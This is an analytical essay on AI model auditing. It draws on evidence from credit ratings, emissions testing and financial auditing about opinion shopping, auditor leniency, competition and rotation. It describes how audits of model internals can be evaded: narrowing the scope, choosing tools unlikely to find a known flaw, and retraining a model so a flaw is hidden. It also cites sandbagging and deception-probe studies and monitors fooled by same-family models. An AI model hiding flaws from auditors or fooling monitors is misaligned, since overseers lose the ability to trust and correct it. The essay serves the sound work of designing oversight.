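More recently, agencies have hidden even some ratings that people use, by giving private letter ratings only to the party that pays for them. American life insurers can show such a rating to their regulators, who treat it like a public one when deciding how much capital the insurer must hold against a bond. A generous rating therefore saves the insurer money, even though the insurer bears the loss if the bond defaults. According to *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026), the share of insurers' bonds with private letter ratings rose from about 5% at the end of 2020 to 10.4%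 at the end of 2024.

Gschossmann and colleagues compared publicly and privately rated bonds from the same company in the same quarter. The capital requirement for privately rated bonds was lower by about 1.9 percentage points of the bond's value. The requirement also fell when a bond moved from a public rating to a private one. Privately rated bonds paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, which suggests that investors thought they were riskier or harder to sell.

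Default rates support the same conclusion, at least for bonds with good ratings. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) found that investment-grade bonds with private letter ratings defaulted at 0.43% a year, compared with 0.09% for those with public ratings. Below investment grade, the rates were similar, at 0.80% for privately rated bonds and 0.87% for publicly rated ones. The investment-grade gap is large in relative terms but is based on few defaults, as only 64 privately rated bonds of any grade defaulted in the sample.

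The private ratings didn't fool investors, who demanded 1.26 percentage points more interest on privately rated bonds, partly because those bonds were harder to resell. Once Drexler and Polacek took a bond's interest rate into account, knowing that its rating was private hardly helped to predict default.

*Rating Without Market Discipline*, another 2026 study, by Li, Oh and Ricciardi, found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to incur a credit loss as publicly rated ones of the same grade, The Royal Gazette reports. Losses were still below 1%. The rating agency KBRA responded with a review of the study's methods, *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing*. KBRA has an obvious commercial interest in the dispute, but low default rates do make it uncertain how much private ratings are inflated.

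US insurance regulators could compare ratings more directly, because their own analysts assess some bonds. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that, for 109 securities that moved to private letter ratings in 2023, they found the private ratings averaged 2.74 notches (steps on the rating scale) above their own assessments. The gap was 3.01 notches at smaller agencies and 1.9 at larger ones. The regulators' association withdrew its 2024 report on private ratings in May 2025 amid arguments between the agencies.

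These studies show inflation in private ratings, but they don't prove that shopping caused it, because none of them counted how many agencies an insurer or borrower approached. Catering would produce much the same numbers. Private ratings make both shopping and catering easier, because outsiders can't compare a generous agency's grades with those of other agencies.

An AI audit report that a developer shows only to selected customers, under a promise of confidentiality, would be quite similar. Its readers would also have less information than Drexler and Polacek's bond investors, who could draw on market prices and a long history of defaults. A hospital choosing an AI model has no comparable record of which certified models later turned out to have hidden flaws.

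### Why a second full audit is difficult

Getting another opinion on a frontier model's internals is much harder than getting another bond rating. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months, or about two person-years. A new auditor may also need security checks, computing equipment and time to adapt its tools to the model, and each additional auditor adds people who could leak the developer's secrets. Developers also have far fewer auditors to choose from than a company that wants to change its financial auditor.

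The developer bears most of these costs before it knows the verdict, which should discourage shopping. For the same reason, a 2008 settlement between New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies required the agencies to charge for the provisional stage of a rating. Sangiorgi and Spatt find that such fees reduce shopping but don't eliminate it.

If a bad verdict threatened a major release, a frontier developer could afford to commission three full audits of a model's internals and disclose only the most favourable. But it would have trouble keeping the other two secret and finishing all three before the release date, so this simplest form of shopping seems unlikely for now. Shopping would be easier with audits that only test a model's outputs, which need less access, and easier still with automated audits, which a developer could repeat until it got a good result.

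Comparing auditors also costs far less than hiring them. A developer can read their published work, ask how they would approach the job and negotiate with the one whose standards look easiest to meet. The sellers who favoured S&P's generous assumption could have done the same. A rule requiring developers to disclose every completed audit would not reveal this kind of shopping.

### Choosing the scope, the method and the model

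A developer doesn't need a second auditor if it can keep the first one from examining a problem. Suppose a developer's internal tests suggest that its model sometimes sabotages other programs but rarely deceives users. The developer could commission an audit of deception alone. Even if an honest and highly competent auditor correctly passed the model, customers might take the pass as a sign that the model was safe in general.

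In the running example, keeping flaws outside the audit's scope could do more harm than shopping among three auditors, which leaves an 8.0% chance of a flaw after a pass. If developers always knew where a flaw was and excluded it, the auditor would pass flawed models as often as sound ones. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the chance of a flaw at 10%. If developers knew where the flaw was only half the time, and the auditor caught other flaws at its usual rate, a pass would leave the chance at 7.3%.

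If the auditor publishes the audit's scope, readers can partly correct for its narrowness. But nearly every audit is narrow for innocent reasons, such as a short deadline or a lack of suitable tools, so readers can't assume that a developer left a topic out because it has something to hide. Apollo's four claims at OpenAI, for example, all concern subversion, which is a sensible subject for a four-month pilot. It would help if the auditor chose the scope, or at least listed any topics the developer refused to let it examine.

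The choice of method offers a similar opportunity, because a tool can make one flaw easier to find and another harder, as Petri's transcripts did on AuditBench. A developer that already suspected a particular flaw could approve the tool least likely to find it. An outsider who read that the auditor had used "state-of-the-art interpretability methods" could not tell that the developer had done this.

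The developer can also change the model. Skreta and Veldkamp describe sellers who received an unwelcome provisional rating and made a tiny change to the asset so that the rating no longer applied. AI developers can do this easily, since they save many versions of a model during training and can make another with a little extra training. A developer could truthfully say that the model it released had never failed an audit, even if an almost identical version had failed a week earlier.

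Most changes after a failed audit are what the public should want, because the developer may have fixed the flaw. But further training can also hide a flaw, as it did on AuditBench. A new auditor who saw only the revised model would have trouble telling whether the flaw had been fixed or hidden. An auditor with access to both versions could compare them, look for traces of the original flaw and test the new model with methods that the developer hadn't seen.

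The companies Kronlund studied published their less favourable ratings after selling their bonds. An AI developer that can ask its assessors to delay publication, as OpenAI can, may also be able to hold back a less favourable assessment until after it releases a model.

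## Does competition among auditors make their verdicts better or worse?

American legislators and regulators have long called for more competition among credit-rating agencies, expecting it to improve ratings. Competition generally rewards firms for serving their customers, and the customers who pay for ratings are the companies that issue the bonds. Patterson (2014), in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, points out that these companies want higher ratings rather than more accurate ones, so competition appears to be serving them well. AI developers that choose and pay their auditors are in much the same position. Competition could still make auditors' verdicts more informative, but only if auditors are worse off for being lenient.

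### What a reputation is worth

Rating agencies have usually answered that their reputation does this. S&P was still claiming in June 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues", according to an analyst's report quoted by Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*. The argument comes down to one condition. An auditor has a financial reason to stay honest if

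chance of exposure × future profit lost on exposure > gain from the false pass

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from each of five clients and looks five years ahead, ignoring interest. One client has a flawed model and will leave unless it gets a pass. A false pass would keep that client for five years, which is worth $10 million to the auditor. Suppose also that exposure would immediately cost the auditor all five clients, worth $50 million. The auditor then makes more money by failing the model only if the chance of exposure is above 20%.

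In this example, the required chance of exposure equals the client's share of the auditor's profit, so it is 2% with 50 such clients and 50% with two. But if the flaw took four years to come to light, the auditor would have only one year's profit, or $10 million, left to lose, and even certain exposure would only cancel the gain.

Competition affects both what an auditor gains from a false pass and what it stands to lose. If a market has only one auditor, a client can't credibly threaten to take its business elsewhere, so the auditor gains little from a false pass. Rivals make that threat credible. They may also push down fees, which reduces the future profit an auditor has to protect but also reduces its gain from a false pass. But clients can leave a disgraced auditor only if they can hire another, so some competition may be necessary for reputation to discipline auditors at all.

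### Buyers who take the verdict at face value

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rater that gets its fee only if the seller publishes the rating. Sellers never pay for a bad rating, so the rater earns nothing by giving one. If the rater reports that an investment is good when its evidence says otherwise, investors catch the lie only if the evidence was right and the investment defaults. If the evidence is right 80% of the time and bad investments default half the time, the chance of exposure is 40%.

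A false rating has value in this model because some investors, called "trusting", take ratings at face value. They may be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investment turns out. The others understand the rater's incentives and ignore a good rating if they expect every seller to get one.

The share of investors who trust ratings can determine whether a rater inflates them. Suppose that without a rating every investor buys one unit for 6, and that a good rating persuades trusting investors to buy two units at 10 each. If 80% of investors are trusting, a seller with a good rating earns 16 per investor in the market by selling only to the trusting ones, compared with 6 without a rating. The rating is therefore worth 10 to the seller, and a rater with no rivals can charge that much for it. If the expected damage to the rater's reputation from inflating the rating is 5,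 it will inflate. If only half of investors are trusting, the rating is worth 4, which is less than the expected damage, so the rater does better by telling the truth.

Inflation is therefore more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. It is also more likely when a client is large or keeps coming back. Large, repeat clients were a concern before the financial crisis, when 12 firms arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in an official sample.

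In this model, the market works less well with two raters than with one under a broad range of assumptions. Investors could in principle learn more from two ratings, but the seller can show trusting investors only the better one, and this choice causes most of the harm. Competition doesn't necessarily make each rater more tempted to lie. A second good rating adds less than the first, so competing raters can charge less for inflated ratings, though each probably also has less future business to lose.

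Reputation can fail to keep a rater honest even when the rater has no competitors. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled a single rater whose reputation changes over time. They found that reputation keeps the rater honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If rating complex products is its main business, the rater is sometimes too lax, and once accurate ratings have earned it a good enough reputation, it inflates every rating. They also show that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years they examined, which fits the prediction but has other possible explanations.

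Losing its reputation may not make a rater stricter. *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, by Baghai and Becker, studied S&P after it lost much of its business in rating commercial mortgage securities because of a procedural mistake. S&P then eased its standards relative to other agencies, and sellers began to hire it for more deals again. A rater chosen by its clients may need a good reputation with them more than with investors.

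Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that reputation does keep ratings sound, and they blame the distortions on regulators' reliance on ratings. The dispute is hard to settle with theory alone, because the answer depends on the chance of exposure and the number of trusting buyers, and the models don't supply either.

### Fitch against the two big agencies

Fitch's growth let economists test how competition affects ratings. The agency remained small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. After several mergers, its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved in industries where Fitch had become a serious rival and in those where it hadn't.

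They found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), company ratings were 0.19 steps higher on average, as if about one company in five had moved up a step. With stricter controls for differences between companies, the figure fell to about one in nine. The effect was larger for companies with a lot of debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

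Ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The interest rates that investors demanded also tracked ratings less closely.

Shopping can't easily explain this. Moody's and S&P rate nearly every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company pays, so a company can't stop either of them from rating its bonds. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. Becker and Milbourn checked for several such changes. They found, for example, that Fitch's share didn't follow industry profits or the demand for debt. Accounting data also predicted default just as well where Fitch's share was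 high, so those industries weren't harder to judge.

These checks did not persuade everyone. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for industry differences that the data don't directly show. Becker and Milbourn themselves mention a study of insurance companies' ratings which found that adding a second agency made ratings more informative. The bond evidence gives some reason to worry about competition, but the case against competition should not rest on it.

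### Emissions tests in New York

Vehicle inspection provides better evidence because researchers can observe millions of verdicts and thousands of inspectors. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Private garages carry out the tests at a price fixed by the state, so they can't compete by charging less. A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business, which is much more profitable than testing. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

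Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controls for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed on average, so this amounts to passing about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates continued to rise until about the sixth. Competition can therefore weaken standards even in a market with few inspectors.

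Bennett and colleagues infer leniency from pass rates and did not retest the cars. What makes their explanation convincing is where the effect appeared:

- Stations that test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a university, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. They have no customers to lose.
- The effect was strong for cars from 1996–2000 and close to zero for newer ones. Testing rules for the older cars made it easier to wipe a fault from the car's computer and still get a pass.
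- Rivals had no clear effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.
- Stations in their first year of business responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did.

The last result may be the most relevant to a young industry. A new station has few loyal customers and can't offer an introductory discount, so leniency is one of the few ways it can attract business. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found a similar pattern in ratings of governments' debt, where the smaller agency DBRS used relatively lenient ratings to gain market share, although pressure from regulators weakened this tendency.

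Competition can lead certifiers to set different standards instead of all lowering them to the same level. In the theoretical model in *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli 2019), one certifier sets a high standard and charges more, while its rival accepts almost anyone for a lower fee. Both benefit because certifiers with different standards have less need to undercut each other. Fazeli found signs of this in ratings of European banks, where S&P was 4.6% less likely than Moody's to award investment grade, and Moody's was 2.3% less likely than Fitch. A two-tier market can be quite informative, since a seller's choice of certifier is a clue to the seller's quality. This fits Lizzeri's result that competing certifiers can reveal more than a monopolist. But both theories assume that certifiers keep to their announced standards and that buyers know those standards. The second assumption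 may not hold for vehicle emissions tests in New York, where drivers seem to know which garages are lenient but the people who breathe the exhaust don't.

### Rivals with different paymasters

The best evidence that competition can help comes from Egan-Jones, a rating agency that competes with S&P but earns its money from investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them, using about 12,000 observations of 588 companies from 1999 to 2011. S&P's ratings became about three times more responsive to changes in a company's risk of default, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the study. S&P's downgrades also moved share prices more, which suggests that they contained more new information.

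S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones gave a lower rating than its own. If it had just been copying useful information, it should have responded to higher ratings too. A better explanation is that a lower rating from a credible rival makes a generous rating embarrassing and more likely to be exposed. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies, but coverage by S&P had no such effect.

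Raters paid by investors are not necessarily more accurate than raters paid by issuers. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid rater Egan-Jones with two issuer-paid raters. They found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Investors can also want generous ratings, as life insurers do when a better grade reduces the capital they must hold. So an outside rival can improve the incumbents' ratings even if its own are no more accurate, as long as it has no reason to be as lenient as they are.

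Kosher certifiers compete for clients, but they have reasons to be careful that New York's garages lack. Timothy Lytton's 2013 book *Kosher* describes how private agencies, paid by food manufacturers, replaced a US system notorious for fraud. These agencies depend on one another. An agency that certifies a biscuit may have to rely on another agency's approval of the flavouring, so it risks its own reputation if the other agency is careless. Each therefore has a reason to watch its rivals and to refuse ingredients certified by those it doesn't trust. A core of religiously observant customers also care strongly about mistakes and tell each other about them. In contrast, no New York garage relies on another's test, and few customers complain when a dirty car passes.

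### Ten auditors with one blind spot

Even honest competition adds little if the competitors all miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey sampling to show how little. A pollster learns less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers, because relatives tend to agree. In the same way, if n auditors make errors with a correlation of r between each pair, then

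effective independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If auditors' opinions are uncorrelated (r = 0), ten auditors give ten independent opinions. If r = 0.5, they give the equivalent of only 1.8. However many auditors there are, the total can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI models from seven families judged other models' answers. The models' nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones, which corresponds to an r of about 0.44.

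The effect appears in the example from earlier sections, where an honest auditor misses 40 of 100 flawed models. Suppose that a certain set of tools can't detect the flaws in 25 of the 100, and that each auditor using those tools also misses a random fifth of the other 75. Each auditor still misses 40, and the correlation between any two auditors' misses is 0.5.

| Auditors | Effective opinions at r = 0.5 | Flawed models that all of them miss, with shared tools | Flawed models that all of them miss, with unrelated errors |
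|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 28 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 26 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 25 | Fewer than 1 |

Adding a second auditor whose errors are unrelated to the first's reduces missed flaws from 40 to 16. Adding auditors who use the same tools as the first can't reduce them below 25, no matter how many there are. A buyer who wants a second opinion should therefore care more about finding a different method than a different firm.

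But different tools can still produce related errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Some cases are hard for everyone, so the last column of the table is a best case.

AI auditing has an additional source of correlation between auditors' errors, because AI models do more and more of the work. In both AuditBench and Pando, an AI agent investigated the models. If competing firms all used agents built on the same developer's model, they would probably miss the same clues. The problem would be worse if that model came from the same family as the one under audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an input that fools a model also tends to fool a monitor from the same family.

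No one has measured r for auditors of model internals. It is unlikely to be close to 1, because different tools gave quite different results on AuditBench. But the field is small, and researchers share tools and publish their methods, so several auditors will probably adopt the same method and miss the same problems.

Shared blind spots also weaken the threat to an auditor's reputation. An auditor that passes a flawed model can fairly say that it met the standard of its profession if every rival would have passed the model too. A dishonest auditor can use the same defence, and outsiders will have trouble telling it from an honest one.

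### Few clients and rare exposure

Frontier AI auditing does not meet the conditions for honest competition well, partly because it has very few clients. Six companies signed the White House Accord, and not all of them build frontier models. If one auditor worked for all six on equal terms, then by the arithmetic above, each false pass would need about a 17% chance of exposure to give the auditor a financial reason to refuse. An auditor whose only client was OpenAI would have no such reason, since it would lose everything by refusing and could lose no more by being caught.

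A chance of 17% seems optimistic. Becker and Milbourn describe feedback on bond ratings as slow and imprecise, even though investors notice when a company defaults. A hidden flaw in an AI model may never cause harm that anyone traces back to it, and the developer may replace the model within months. Even if someone discovers the flaw, the auditor may escape blame. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default, investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake, but admit that this is "somewhat extreme". With tools that miss as much as current ones do, an AI auditor could nearly always claim an honest mistake, or point out that the developer had updated the model since the audit.

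These calculations assume that auditors care only about money, which is unfair to the current ones. METR and Transluce still depend on developers for access, but many of their staff presumably entered the field because they worry about dangerous AI. They probably also care more about their reputation among other researchers than about a developer's goodwill. For now, these motives protect the quality of verdicts better than competition does.

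Auditors may become more lenient if the market grows. The Accord creates a sudden demand for auditors, and new firms will compete for that business. If they behave like New York's new garages, they will be the most lenient, and established auditors will feel pressure to follow. The model by Mathis and colleagues suggests that a firm with a large business outside AI, such as Schellman with its cybersecurity work, would be a safer auditor because a scandal could damage that business too. But a general audit firm is less likely to have the expertise to examine an AI model's internals, and a specialist such as Goodfire has less outside income to protect.

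AI auditors could come to police one another, as kosher certifiers do. A firm that certifies a hospital's diagnostic system may have to rely on someone else's audit of the underlying model. It would share the embarrassment if that audit turned out to be worthless, so it would have a reason to reject careless auditors' work. But it would need a way to find out which auditors were careless, which is harder with a neural network than with an ingredient list.

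An equivalent of Egan-Jones is possible for open-weight models but not for closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine its internals without the developer's permission, so an insurer or a foundation could pay for an unsolicited audit and publish the result. Closed models include the most capable ones now on sale, and their developers could refuse access. Becker and Milbourn describe the same divide in finance, where agencies could rate ordinary corporate bonds from public accounts, but a bank selling complex securities could prevent a rating by withholding the data.

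## Do auditors soften their verdicts to keep a client, and does rotation help?

An AI developer that dislikes an auditor's verdict can choose a different auditor next time. Companies have long had a similar choice with financial auditors. The record of financial auditing is more useful than anything available in AI so far, because thousands of companies have changed auditors and some later went bankrupt.

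### Pressure without a threat

Most audits involve judgement calls. Suppose a deception probe flags 3% of a model's conversations, and the auditor can't tell whether the cause is deception or a harmless quirk. The auditor could defend calling this either "a serious concern" or "a matter to keep watching". If it thinks it would lose the client by choosing the first phrase, it has a reason to choose the second, even if nobody at the developer has mentioned the contract.

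New auditors face this pressure most. Suppose the first audit of a developer's models costs the auditor $3 million, because it has to learn how the models work, and each later audit costs $2 million. To win the client, the auditor charges $2.25 million a year. It loses $750,000 in the first year, earns back $250,000 in each later year, and breaks even at the end of the fourth. If the developer dismisses the auditor after one year, the auditor never recovers the loss.

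Financial auditors do discount in this way. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (2015) that new auditors in Italy charged 16% less than normal while working 17% more hours, which comes to about 28% less per hour. The auditors more than recovered the discount through later fees, but only because they kept the client.

A client that dismisses its auditor also has to find a successor and wait while the successor learns the job. The threat of dismissal is therefore most credible when the client expects a much more favorable verdict from another auditor.

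### Do companies dismiss auditors to get a better opinion?

Companies want a clean opinion on their accounts. An auditor with reservations can instead give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for a stated problem. The auditor can also add a going-concern warning, which means it has substantial doubt that the company will survive the next year. Such a warning can lower the share price and make it harder for the company to borrow.

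Chow and Rice (1982) studied a random sample of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, but they didn't systematically move to auditors that had issued fewer qualified opinions. Limited evidence also suggested that the companies that switched were no more likely to get a clean opinion afterwards. On these results, companies may have tried to shop for opinions, but they didn't succeed.

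The economist Clive Lennox argued in 2000 that the opinion a company receives should be compared with the one it would probably have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching auditors. Comparing opinions before and after a switch can't settle whether switching helps the company. Suppose a company received a qualified opinion last year and its finances have since got worse. Its old auditor would qualify the accounts again with 80% probability, and a new one with 60%. If the company switches and gets another qualified opinion, the before-and-after comparison shows no improvement, even though switching reduced the risk by 20 percentage points.

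Nobody can observe that opinion, so Lennox estimated it. He used data on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed, and worked out how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depended on a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether the auditor was new. This gave two probabilities for each company:

expected gain from switching = chance of an unfavourable opinion if it stays − chance if it switches

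He then found, in British data from 1988 to 1994, that companies with more to gain from switching auditors were more likely to switch. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) found the same in 828 dismissals by American companies between 1996 and 1998. The last row of the table is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of dismissals.

| Dismissals | Number | Average change in the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion |
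|---|---|---|
| Those the method attributes to shopping | 142 | 18.0 points lower |
| All others | 686 | 1.7 points higher |
| Total | 828 | 1.7 points lower |

The last row shows why the earlier research found nothing. Most companies that change auditors do so for other reasons, such as lower fees, and their new auditors are slightly stricter. Combining them with the 17% that appear to have shopped hides most of the shoppers' gain.

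The 17% is an estimate of motive and could be wrong. The method counts a dismissal as shopping whenever the predicted risk falls, so it must include some companies that only wanted a cheaper audit. A company that switches after a bad opinion may also be recovering in ways its accounts don't yet show, which would make the new auditor look more lenient than it is. But two other facts support Lennox's reading. The suspected shoppers dismissed their auditors an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest, so they would have had a better idea of the coming opinion. Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the audit, also approved only 37.8% of the suspicious dismissals, compared with 64.7% of the others.

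The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes a later study that measured the harm among about 3,560 American companies in financial distress. It classed 57% as shoppers, including many that kept an auditor because a new one would probably have been stricter. That percentage overstates deliberate shopping, since plenty of companies would have made the favourable choice by chance. Going-concern warnings went to 16% of the shoppers and 28% of the others. Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19% of the non-shoppers.

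These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for each group if we use the share of all companies with clean opinions to approximate the share among survivors. For companies that hadn't shopped, a clean opinion cut the odds of bankruptcy to about a quarter of their previous level (0.19 / 0.72). For shoppers, it cut them only to about half (0.45 / 0.84).

Only shoppers that had switched auditors were more likely than non-shoppers to have misstated accounts. The first-year loss could explain this, since a new auditor needs to keep the client to recover that loss and an established one has already recovered it. An earlier working paper from the same team, *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014), found that shoppers also paid their new auditors higher fees, which suggests that some were buying leniency.

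Choi and colleagues distinguish this from switching to an auditor that honestly takes a different view, which also happens. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) examined American companies that moved from one office of an audit firm to another. Those that avoided a warning by switching tended to be at low risk of bankruptcy, and they chose offices that gave few false warnings. Their accounts were better afterwards than those of companies that tried to avoid a warning this way and failed.

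An AI developer could have an equally good reason to leave its auditor. In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors wrongly flagged all three sound models. Any developer would want to replace an auditor that did this, but outsiders would have trouble distinguishing that developer from one escaping a correct verdict.

### Selling repairs and verdicts to the same client

If an auditor also sells its client other services, the client can punish it by letting a consulting contract lapse, which attracts less attention than firing the auditor. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year, after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved.

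The SEC had tried to separate auditing from most consulting shortly before this. It failed mainly because it lacked evidence that consulting compromised auditors' independence, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The SEC settled for requiring companies to disclose what they pay their auditors for each kind of work. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from providing the listed companies they audit with services such as bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and internal audit.

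The evidence for a ban remained weak. Most academic studies found little sign that consulting fees made audits worse, although some later researchers argued that those studies used methods biased against finding harm. There is also a reasonable argument that consulting for a client improves the audit, because a firm that has worked on the client's systems knows where errors are likely to occur. Hiring one firm for both jobs also costs less than hiring two that each have to learn the business.

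This argument is stronger for AI than for accounting. An auditor of a model's internals needs tools fitted to that model, and a company that has spent months debugging the model already has them. Joint work can also give the auditor access. The DRCF, a group of British regulators, reported in *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) that AI assurance providers often struggle to get access to their clients' systems and data, and that some respond by placing staff in the client's teams. Many providers also offered to help fix the weaknesses they found.

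But selling repairs distorts both the private finding and the public verdict. Before the repair, the firm gains by finding many flaws, including some that may not matter. After the repair, it can't fail the model without admitting that its own work failed. Selling tools creates a similar problem, because if a developer's monitors run on the auditor's software, a finding that they miss deception also reflects badly on the auditor's product. Goodfire, which sells such tools and is helping OpenAI debug its training, would face both problems if it went on to certify the resulting model.

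A rule modelled on the American one would let a company like Goodfire audit any developer that doesn't buy its other services. That is probably the right default, even though the evidence from accounting is thin, because auditors of model internals don't yet have the detailed standards that limit how far a conflicted accountant can soften a verdict. If the firm that debugged a model gave its tools and notes to the auditor, the auditor could use much of what that firm had learned. It would still need some methods of its own, or it would miss the same flaws as the debuggers.

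### Changing the firm or changing the partner

Rotation rules limit how long an auditor can keep a client. Under firm rotation, the client must hire a different audit firm. Under partner rotation, the firm stays but puts a different partner in charge. Only firm rotation removes the firm's interest in the client's future fees.

American law requires audit partners to rotate off a client after five years and stay away for another five. Under a 2014 European Union reform, listed companies, banks and insurers must normally change audit firm after ten years, and the partner in charge must change after seven.

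Italy has much longer experience with firm rotation, which it made law in 1975. Until 2006, Italian companies appointed an auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, so the auditor had to leave after nine years. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta used this limit to test whether auditors go easier on clients they hope to keep. An auditor could hope for renewal in its first two terms but not in its third, when it also knew that a competitor would soon look over its work.

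They examined 1,184 sets of annual accounts from 171 listed companies between 1985 and 2004. Their main measure starts from working capital, which is roughly what a company expects to receive soon minus what it will soon have to pay:

abnormal working capital = this year's working capital − (last year's working capital / last year's sales) × this year's sales

A high figure can mean that the company is overstating its profits, for instance by counting payments that customers may never make. On average, the figure was lower in the auditor's last term than in its first by 1.2% of sales, or €1.2 million for a company with sales of €100 million. Auditors apparently became stricter once their contract could not be renewed.

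Cameran, Francis and colleagues also studied Italy but concluded that its experience does not support mandatory rotation. They found that the quality of accounts was lower in the first three years after a company changed audit firms than in later years. Rotation was also expensive, partly because outgoing auditors charged 7% more than normal in their final year.

Both studies find that the early years are the worst, but they explain this differently. If auditors improve by learning, accounts should get noticeably better between the first and second terms. If the hope of renewal holds auditors back, the improvement should come in the third. The simple averages in the study by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta slightly favour the renewal explanation, with no significant change between the first and second terms and, on one measure, a marginally significant change between the second and third.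 But the study also reports that 58% of the suspensions Italy's stock market regulator imposed on audit partners concerned auditors in their first term, with fewer in each later term. That looks more like inexperience, so both effects are probably real.

The large majority of these companies kept their auditor for the full nine years. If the hope of renewal made auditors lenient, it did so even though companies hardly ever dismissed them. Even on the reading most favourable to rotation, the benefit came from the auditor knowing it could not be reappointed, not from the arrival of a new firm, which was costly.

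Rotating the partner who leads an audit costs less than rotating the whole firm, but it also seems to achieve less. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors. They found that, on average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's five-year term, and a new partner's fresh look brought little benefit. Fees fell and working hours rose after a change of partner, then both gradually reversed.

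An earlier version, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), covers 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner. Its tests could have detected a change in one measure of accounting quality as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year, so a small sample probably doesn't explain why they found no effect. Companies did announce corrections to past accounts more often in the two years after a new partner arrived, which is one sign of a fresh look. The 431 changes of audit firm were more disruptive. Regulators were more likely to find faults in the new firm's first audit, probably because the firm didn't yet know the client, though companies that change firms voluntarily may also be harder to audit.

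The findings on partners make sense because a new partner uses the same methods and the firm still wants next year's fee. Changing partners also seems to be a poor way to shop for a favourable opinion. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain got more favourable opinions by changing audit firm but not by changing partner. However, an earlier study of China found successful shopping among partners too.

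The effect of requiring both kinds of rotation, as the EU does, is harder to predict. According to a European Accounting Association summary of research on Italy, which added partner rotation in 2006, the combination may bring a fresh perspective more often but give auditors less reason to put effort into learning about a client.

### Would rotation work for AI?

Rotation would disrupt audits more in AI than in accounting. A company's books follow the same rules from year to year, and any large audit firm can read them. But a new auditor of a model's internals needs time for clearance and set-up. Suppose this takes three months and the developer replaces its main model every nine months. If the auditor changed with every model, a third of each model's life would pass before the audit could properly begin.

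An experienced replacement with no ties to the developer would also be hard to find. The DRCF's interviews suggest that a newcomer would struggle to hire, because assurance providers had trouble finding people with the full range of skills.

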